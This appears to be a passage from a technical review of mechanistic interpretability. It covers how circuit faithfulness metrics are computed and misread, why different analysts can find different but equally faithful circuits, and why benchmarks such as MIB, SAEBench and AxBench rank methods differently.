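faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full-model score − ablated score)

The two versions probably agree here, since a model with no information about the names should favour neither. They can differ a lot on other tasks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. The fully ablated model was right about 33% of the time by chance. If a full model got 90% and a circuit 60%, the simple ratio would be 67%, but the formula would give (60 − 33)/(90 − 33), or 47%.

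**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues found that it matters when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. To test for this kind of redundancy, they removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and the model M, and compared the resulting scores:

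incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The gap should be small for every K, but 26 heads have 67 million possible subsets, so the researchers had to sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09. That happens to be 87% of 3.56 as well, but here a high figure is bad, because it means that the circuit and the model respond very differently to the same damage.

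**Minimality** is the test of whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. All 26 heads passed, but some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a favourable set for each head. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

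Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Leaving out the opposing heads probably helped, because they lower the logit difference. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit, even though it did worse on completeness when whole classes of heads were removed from it.

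### How the same circuit can score 87% or 150%

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection among the 26 heads intact, including some that aren't in the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit. They report a score close to 150% in a blog post with the same title as the paper it accompanies, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. A score of 150% is no better than 50%, because it means the isolated circuit exaggerates the model's preference for the right name by half.

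Miller and colleagues also found that the score fell when they took replacement activations from individual prompts instead of an average, and when they ablated the parts outside the circuit at every position in the sentence instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies. Prompts that put the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ...") scored higher than prompts that put it second. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average. About four were enough to reproduce the published 87%, but they suspect that an average over so few still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

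The order of averaging matters too, as it did for variance explained. Suppose the full model scores 4, 2 and 0.5 on three prompts, the circuit scores 4, 2 and 0, and the ablated model scores 0 on all of them. The ratio of the averages is

(4 + 2 + 0) / (4 + 2 + 0.5) = 92%

The ratios for the individual prompts are 100%, 100% and 0%, and their average is 67%. The first method gives little weight to the third prompt because the model barely prefers either name there, while the second weights all three prompts equally.

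For the real circuit, the average of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of averages, which can happen if the circuit overshoots on prompts where the full model's score is small. If the circuit scored 2 instead of 0 on the third prompt, the ratio of averages would be 123% and the average of ratios 200%. Some of the real prompts scored over 10,000%. A prompt reaches 10,000% if the logit difference is 0.01 in the full model and 1 in the circuit. Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, but a few prompts like these can dominate it. Either average can also look good when few individual prompts are close to 100%, as they found for this circuit, so the spread across prompts is worth publishing alongside the average.

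Different ablation methods can answer different questions. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the components that work this out. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose which name. For some choices, though, one method is correct and the others are mistakes. Miller and colleagues, for example, recommend testing a circuit made of connections by ablating connections.

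Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, using tiny transformers built from a known program rather than trained. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting its activation to zero breaks the program, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing. The connection is therefore part of the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. Three automatic search methods had seemed to perform poorly on these models because the reference circuits assumed zero ablation while the searches used replacement. When the searches and reference circuits used the same ablation method, all three found the correct circuit.

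The choice of prompts can make as much difference. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic search to find name circuits in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts that mentioned three people. A circuit's score for a task may therefore apply only to one way of phrasing it, although these circuits were much weaker than the hand-made one and don't show how that one would have scored.

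### Testing what the parts do

Faithfulness depends only on which parts are in the circuit. If Wang and colleagues had swapped their descriptions of what the name movers and the S-inhibition heads do, their circuit's faithfulness would still have been 87%.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the descriptions as well. The analyst states which parts matter and what each one represents, and the method makes every substitution that this hypothesis permits. For example, if an analyst claims that a duplicate token head signals only the position of the first "John", the head's output should be interchangeable with its output on any other prompt where the repeated name first appears in the same position, even if the name is different. Parts that supposedly don't matter receive activations from random inputs. The method makes all these substitutions at once and works back through the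 network, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of texts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research first tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis had three parts: which heads determine the output, how two of them check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match, and how another checks the nesting. On a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the model's normal loss, the first two parts recovered 88%, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. Recovery falls as a hypothesis gets more specific because specific claims permit more substitutions, which give them more chances to be wrong.

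The standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, seemed good but scored poorly when tested. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. In the standard account, the query carries the current token, each key carries the token before its position, and each value carries the token at its position. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account in a two-layer model, on text where induction was likely to help. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Scores are expressed as shares of this 0.053 difference.

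| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds other first-layer heads, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Restricts those heads again, but treats three as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

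The standard account holds up fairly well when only the values are tested, but testing all three inputs together gives a loss of about 0.194, much closer to the ablated model's than to the original's. The account is right that the heads continue repeated sequences, but it leaves out much of the information that determines where they attend.

Redwood Research preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91% because the last one makes more specific claims. Recovery can be misleading without a measure of specificity. For example, a hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no substitutions, so it scores 100% without explaining anything.

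A high score doesn't guarantee that a specific hypothesis is right, either. Redwood Research warns that leaving out parts that work against a behaviour can make an incomplete explanation look better, as probably happened with the simpler name circuit. A few months after publication, one of the method's developers wrote in the comments that they were "pretty confused" about what the percentages meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but nobody knew how useful an explanation with a much lower score would be. Neel Nanda worried that the method might be too strict about what counts as a legitimate circuit. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later described the method's results on the name circuit as mediocre.

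The comments also suggest judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Wang and colleagues had already tried this. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. Even so, the result supports their account of what the heads do, unlike the 87% figure.

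### What copy suppression explains 76.9% of

Nanda's best example of a partial explanation was one of the heads that make the right answer less likely in the name task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, mainly keeps the model from repeating itself. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war". This worsens predictions in the name task, where the right answer is a repetition, but improves them on ordinary text.

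McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. To calculate this, they built a restricted version of the head that could do almost nothing except suppress copying. They measured how far it moved the model's next-word probabilities from their normal values, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then compared this with the shift when they replaced the head's direct effect with its average:

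effect explained = 1 − (average KL with the restricted head / average KL with the direct effect averaged out)

If averaging out the head's direct effect shifts the probabilities by 0.100, restricting the head shifts them by about 0.023. The 76.9% is therefore a share of one head's direct effect on the output, averaged over a large collection of web text. It doesn't mean that 76.9% of GPT-2 small is explained, since the model has 143 other heads, or that the explanation covers 76.9% of the times the head acts. It also leaves out the head's effect through later layers, although most of the head's effect on the loss is direct.

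KL divergence also makes partial success look better than a linear scale would, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change. A restricted head that reproduced half of the original's effect on every word's score would leave an error half as large and a KL divergence about a quarter as large, so it would score about 75%. The real restricted head doesn't simply halve the effect, but a reader could easily misread its 76.9% as meaning that less than a quarter of the effect is missing.

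The score was higher where the head mattered more, reaching 88.1% on the 1% of text where removing it changed the predictions most. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain when copy suppression switches on or how strongly.

The same paper also reports that copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair in the name task, meaning 39% of the compensation by later heads when the name movers are missing. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the two opposing heads suppress it less. Other heads, including the backup heads, supply the rest of the compensation.

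### The measures that circuit papers use now

Most recent circuit papers still use versions of these measures. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the normalised formula to the logit difference for each pair of prompts, then averages the ratios. It selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness, following a procedure from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). A score of about 85% therefore mostly reflects the threshold, and the size of the circuit is more informative. *MechRL* (2026) uses KL divergence instead, scaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

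Other papers score circuits at many sizes. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common summaries, which the MIB benchmark also uses. One is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and the other is the area between that curve and 1. Only the second penalises a circuit for overshooting 1. For example, if a circuit scores 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, its average faithfulness is a perfect 1.0, but its average distance from 1 is 0.5.

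*Slaying the Hydra* also measures how much damage researchers do when they remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. A score of 1 on this measure, called "kill", means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every component under consideration. The three name movers would score only about 0.05, because the backup heads take over.

The way researchers isolate a circuit still affects its score. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens from five small Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection from the chosen components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit. For the name circuit, extra connections had brought a score of nearly 150% down. Researchers therefore can't assume that this shortcut biases scores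 in a predictable direction and correct for it. (Repeated searches also found different circuits that worked equally well, which is a problem for anyone who expects two analysts to agree.)

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size by how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts. The published name circuit did so 99% of the time, since a circuit can lose 13% of the logit difference and still favour the right name almost every time. But in 13.2–24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit that agreed with the model less often ranked higher on faithfulness based on KL divergence.

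Some of these reversals are expected, because a tiny shift in probability can change the model's answer when two words are nearly tied, while a large shift may not change it when one word is well ahead. Agreement on answers isn't a perfect standard either, because Geng and colleagues also had to ablate the rest of the model to measure it. They suspected that a circuit sometimes scores higher on faithfulness because it works well with the replacement activations. To check, they restored selected activations from the intact model for 100 persistent reversals, and 96 of the rankings flipped.

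## Would two competent analysts report the same explanation?

Even with better measures of faithfulness, two different circuits in the same network could both get a perfect score, and an analyst couldn't use the score to choose which one to report. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. An explanation is non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations pass every test researchers have set, so running the same tests on more data doesn't narrow them down.

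### Two perfect circuits in one small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and should compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. It has four neurons, each of which is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds neurons 1, 3 and 4, subtracts neuron 2, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| Inputs on | Neuron 1: at least one on | Neuron 2: both on | Neuron 3: only A on | Neuron 4: only B on | Total | Total from 1 and 2 alone | Total from 3 and 4 alone |
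|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One analyst, Ada, sets neurons 3 and 4 to zero and finds that the network still gets all four cases right. She reports that it checks for "at least one, but not both". Another analyst, Ben, sets neurons 1 and 2 to zero, gets the same result, and reports that the network checks for "only A, or only B". Each circuit is 100% faithful, and they have no neurons in common.

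Further tests show that both accounts are incomplete. Removing neuron 2 from the full network makes it answer wrongly when both inputs are on, which Ben wouldn't expect because neuron 2 isn't in his circuit. Removing neurons 1 and 2 together changes none of the answers, which Ada wouldn't expect. Stricter tests can therefore rule out some explanations, but many published circuits have only passed the kind of test that Ada and Ben ran. Either of them could truthfully write that "a circuit explains 100% of the behaviour". If they wrote "the circuit", readers would wrongly conclude that nothing else in the network could produce that behaviour.

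Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR so that they could check every possible explanation. They tried two strategies. In "where-then-what", an analyst finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", the analyst starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that carry out its steps.

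In one XOR network, the first strategy gave 85 circuits with no errors. These had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a function with only four possible inputs. The second strategy gave 159 perfect ways to match an algorithm to the network, even after leaving out those with unnecessary parts. Larger networks had far more explanations, with one median count rising from 38 to 910,000. A network that reads handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits.

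Some of these differences may matter little. In the four-neuron network, Ada could treat neuron 1 being inactive as the signal, label it "neither input is on", and get a different formula that gives the same answers. Most readers would consider that a change of wording. The difference between Ada's and Ben's circuits is more important because they lead to different predictions about how changing the network will affect it. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Either circuit is enough to predict the network's answers, but disabling the behaviour requires knowing about both.

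### Alternatives in pretrained models

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* does this with groups of 12, each of which has 4,096 subsets. It starts from a demonstration by Goodfire in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the experimenters removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect, so the group matters, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all 18 are needed or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

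The follow-up study used three much smaller models and didn't test those 18 neurons. Its questions require two steps, such as going from The Lion King to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, the experimenter chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have on a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the intermediate answer, here Simba, more likely than the final answer, Scar. For the Lion King question, four of the 12 neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

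Across the three models, the full group of 12 chosen neurons changed the model's preference on 28 questions. On 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. More alternatives may exist, since the search covered only those 12 neurons. Alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 questions, versus 4 of 13 when it was more confident), but the experimenter chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. An analyst who reports that "these 12 neurons" produce an answer may therefore have found a group that is sufficient but not necessary.

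Analysts can also disagree because they used different prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on the name task and found that it varied widely from prompt to prompt. Circuit searches average such effects, or estimates of them, over a sample of prompts and then keep the connections that score highest.

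Suppose a connection has an effect of 0.9 on one prompt in ten and no effect on the rest. Its true average effect is 0.09, and the search keeps any connection whose average in the sampled prompts is above 0.095. If Ada and Ben each draw 100 prompts at random, each has about a 42% chance of drawing enough of the relevant prompts to keep the connection. They will disagree about it nearly half the time, even though they used the same method on the same model. In real searches on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits.

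### Running one analysis 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often such differences would change what an analyst reports. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale varied seven choices in analyzing GPT-2 small on the name task: the objective of the search, the ablation method, the altered prompts that supply replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the pass threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale also registered the analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick the most dramatic result.

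The plan had 18,480 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. One search objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a result, and the other 8,279 found no circuit that met the pass threshold. Fixed code then turned each circuit into one of nine short claims about where in the model the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

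The flip rate is the probability that two specifications chosen at random lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five report one claim, three report another and two report a third. They form 45 pairs. Of these, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

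The figure for the 7,561 results was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Mahale considers these two claims contradictory.

| Pairs compared | Share with different claims |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs that used the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
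| Pairs of equal size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of equal size, with size left out of the claim | 38.2% |

Agreeing on an evaluation metric helped more than standardising any of the other six choices, but most pairs still disagreed. Circuit size, which results from those choices, mattered more. Of the 32,491 connections in the whole model, about a third of the circuits had 10 and more than a quarter had 10,000. Analysts with circuits of such different sizes are answering different questions, so "late layers" could be right about the few strongest connections and "early layers" about the full set.

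Differences in circuit size also account for much of the low overlap in the study, where the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. Mahale measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is 0.1%. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many connections as the smaller in about 47% of pairs. The overlap in those pairs could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained every connection of the smaller one. The 4% median is therefore weak evidence that analysts find different things.

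The 27.1% is a fairer measure, but it averages over large and small circuits, which gave very different results. At 5,000 connections or more, every specification led to the same claim. This agreement means little, because random circuits of that size include parts of every component and also always lead to a single claim. Among circuits of equal size with no more than 2,000 connections, about 45% of pairs disagreed. An analyst would normally want to publish these smaller circuits, since a circuit containing a third of the model's connections hardly simplifies it.

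Discovered circuits agreed more often than random ones of equal size, so the searches were finding real structure. At 50 connections, the flip rate was 46% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones.

### Who counts as a competent analyst?

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to submit to a regulator. A claim is "filable" if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of specifications that lead to the commonest claim and α is the tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of specifications must agree. The name circuit reached 41.1%. Even a simpler version with only two possible claims reached just 72.9%.

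The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But analysts can agree on something false, and vague claims make agreement easier. If the code had summarized every circuit as "several components contribute", π* would have been 100%. The result also depends on which settings count as reasonable, because adding many poor ones lowers π* and leaving out ones that give different explanations raises it.

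Mahale's smallest circuits picked the right name only about 51% of the time, close to chance for two names, whereas the full model almost always prefers the right one. A careful analyst would probably have rejected such circuits. Comprehensiveness, a metric based on the effect of removing a circuit, rejected only 13 of 3,960 specifications, while the other three metrics rejected 63–78%. The 73.2% therefore measures how much published settings allow a claim to vary. Analysts who checked that their circuits could do the task might disagree considerably less.

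Mahale is the study's only author and also wrote the code that turns circuits into claims. Changing the boundaries of the size categories moved the flip rate only between 70% and 77%. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared, and it is unclear whether larger models would give higher or lower figures.

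### Different parts, same computation

Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues argue that this explains much of the variation between circuits. For their copying task, they ran separate searches on common and rare words and found different circuits. But a circuit found on one group of words generally worked well on the others, so the differences did not necessarily reflect separate mechanisms in the models.

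In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same group of words, yet the circuits performed about equally well on new data. Together, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five word samples recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable routes, and that no one should treat a single circuit as the unique mechanism.

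Their tests could have missed a real difference, so they also ran the tests on a case with a known answer. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that in six of the models, the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The same method then found circuits with different structures for the two rules, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

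Mahale replies that the circuits in the larger grid are not interchangeable. Pairs of them agreed on whether a prompt was answered correctly 60.3% of the time, but two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits averaged 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got wrong would hardly help predict which ones another got wrong.

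This is good evidence against treating the circuits as identical, but it doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits performed close to chance, and two sets of random guesses have a kappa of about zero. The best circuits were right about 95% of the time, so they agreed on most prompts and differed mainly in which few they got wrong. The ablations could have caused some of those mistakes.

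The same correction weakens one part of the opposing case. Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of individual examples in all but the smallest model. But those circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy, depending on the model, and two circuits with independent errors would agree about as often, on about 79% of examples at 88% accuracy and 92% at 96% accuracy. The stronger evidence for the opposing case is that circuits transfer between groups of words and that the shared core performs so well.

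The two studies may disagree partly because they used different search methods. Mahale used attribution methods, which estimate each connection's effect from gradients instead of ablating it. Makou and colleagues mainly used a slower method that tests connections by ablation. An attribution method they tried at the same circuit size recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for the slower method. They also kept most analytic choices fixed and varied the prompts' wording. It is quite possible that one good method finds interchangeable circuits while the full range of published settings does not.

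If the circuits are interchangeable, two analysts can list different connections and both be right that their circuit explains 90% of a behaviour. If Mahale's results hold more widely, analysts may disagree even about roughly where the behaviour happens, however high the percentage is.

One response is to combine many analyses. *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, a method that repeats a search with different settings and keeps the connections that appear in more than half of the runs. This removes connections that depend on one arbitrary choice, but it can also discard real alternatives. If half the runs on the XOR network found Ada's two neurons and half found Ben's, no neuron would appear in more than half of them, and the consensus circuit would be empty. The shared core in the copying task shows that a consensus can work well in practice. Mahale didn't test a consensus circuit,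 so we don't know whether the connections that recur most often across the 7,561 results could do the name task on their own.

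## Why do interpretability benchmarks disagree about which methods work?

Researchers could avoid some disagreements between analysts by fixing a test in advance and applying it to every method. Several groups have built benchmarks for this purpose since 2024. Most of their apparently conflicting results are compatible, because the benchmarks set different tasks and give each method different amounts of help. For example, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beat the raw dimensions of a model's activations on one benchmark but not on another. SAEs also steer a model's behaviour either badly or about as well as light fine-tuning, depending on how researchers choose the features.

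### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues created RAVEL in 2024 to test whether a method can separate related facts inside a language model. For example, an experimenter tries to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The method identifies the part of the activation at "Paris" that supposedly carries the country, and the experimenter replaces it with the same part from "Tokyo". The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score how often the other facts stay the same.

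A method that copied the whole activation from "Tokyo" would change every fact, so it would get 100% for cause, 0% for isolation and 50% on average. A method that changed nothing would also average 50%. To do well, a method has to find the part of the activation that encodes the country and separate it from the part that encodes the language.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) includes a version of this test among its eight measures of SAE quality. One of Google's public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.71 over five runs by Chanin. A supervised method in SAEBench, which learned its own directions and trained for longer, scored 0.87. Between runs, the SAE's cause score varied about twenty times as much as the average of its cause and isolation scores, so isolation must have fallen whenever cause rose. Reporting only the cause score could therefore make a more disruptive intervention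 look better.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to other tasks in one of its two tracks. A researcher first proposes a variable that the model might compute, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. She then runs the model on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and copies the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry from that run into a run on 17 + 25. If she has the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

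The supervised method in this track, distributed alignment search, uses the proposed variable to learn new directions in the activations. The other methods start from ready-made units and learn which of them to swap. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent:

| Units swapped | Answer to a science question, average over layers | Same, best layer | Position of the answer, average over layers | Facts about cities, average over layers |
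|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 88 | 94 | 76 | 65 |
| Raw dimensions of the activation | 82 | 99 | 63 | 55 |
| Principal components | 78 | 98 | 64 | 55 |
| SAE features | 70 | 89 | 54 | 55 |
| The whole activation | 63 | 100 | 43 | 48 |

Supervision helps most, and SAE features do no better than raw dimensions. The ranking also depends on whether researchers average scores across layers or use only the best layer. When the task is to locate the answer to a science question, swapping the whole activation ranks last on average but first at the best layer, probably because at some layer the activation holds little that matters except the answer.

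Mueller and colleagues conclude from these results that SAE features are no better than neurons, but they call any single dimension of a hidden vector a neuron. Most of their experiments used the residual stream, and the benchmark didn't test the neurons inside MLP blocks, so the finding doesn't support Cammarata's case for reading those neurons.

A low score can also mean that the proposed variable is wrong. No method found the carried 1 in Gemma's addition, where average scores ranged from 30% to 33%, about chance. The model may add some other way, or it may store the carry in a form that these methods can't separate from everything else.

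### A search that wins on one test and fails on another

MIB's other track compares methods for finding the circuit behind a task, such as choosing between two names or answering science questions. Mueller and colleagues measured how far each method's circuits were from perfect faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and averaged the results. Zero is the best score, and random circuits get about 0.7. The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients in several steps. It scored 0.03 on the name task in GPT-2 small and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1-8B.

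A slower method that measured each effect exactly, by replacing one connection at a time, did not consistently beat the estimates. It scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where the estimates scored 0.03. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method suffered because its slowness limited it to fewer examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

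They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit for the name task, so they could check directly whether each search found the right connections. On this test, a perfect score is 1 and guessing should average 0.5. The exact method scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random circuits, although it had come first on GPT-2 small.

The known circuit also exposes a weakness in the main score. The benchmark's faithfulness test replaces activations with those from an altered prompt, and search methods did better when they used the same kind of replacement. On GPT-2 small, where lower scores are better, a simpler gradient method scored 0.03 with matching replacements and 0.28 with average activations. On the model with the known circuit, where higher scores are better, average activations did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73, so some of the large advantage on GPT-2 small probably came from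 searching under the same conditions as the test.

### Which SAE is better?

SAEBench compares SAEs with one another to test whether the standard scores for reconstruction and sparsity predict how well an SAE does on other measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality at once, came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction would have rejected it.

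The likely reason is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both on the word "pig". If it learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead, only one is active, so the code is sparser and reconstruction is just as good. But an analyst who labels the second feature "mammal" will be wrong about pigs. In most designs, absorption got worse as the SAEs got larger, even though their reconstruction improved.

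Chanin later tested the measures themselves and advised researchers to stop using two of the five on which Matryoshka had won. One is spurious correlation removal, in which experimenters train a classifier of professions on data where profession and gender are correlated, delete the SAE features most associated with gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The other is targeted probe perturbation, in which they delete the features for one profession and check whether only the classifier for that profession gets worse.

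Both scores could fall as an SAE trained, which would imply that training made it worse. Chanin also used artificial activations with known features, which let him include a perfect SAE in the comparison. The perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones. That measure followed true quality fairly well in his main test, with a rank correlation of 0.65 at the usual setting, but the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variations of the artificial model. Matryoshka's other three wins don't depend on either measure.

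Some disagreements within SAEBench are mostly noise. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. When he compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, it was 0.08, so a variant's rank on one measure barely predicted its rank on another. He trained each variant three times, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. On several others, a different variant won in each round of training.

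### Detecting a concept and making the model talk about it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with ordinary ways of controlling a model on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. In detection, a method has to tell passages that contain a concept from passages that don't, and guessing scores 0.5. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

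A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and an answer with a zero on any rating scores zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball" until the text becomes incoherent.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
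|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe, a classifier trained on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |

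The two SAE rows use the same SAEs, but choosing each concept's feature with labelled examples closes 90% of the gap to the best detection score. So the SAEs did poorly at detection mostly because concepts were matched to the wrong features, not because suitable features were missing. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, which tend to pick up individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Even the improved score isn't strong evidence of insight into the model, since counting words does about as well without looking inside it.

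The linear probe almost tied for first at detection but did worse than the SAEs at steering. A direction can be an excellent sign that a concept is present even if steering the model along it has little useful effect.

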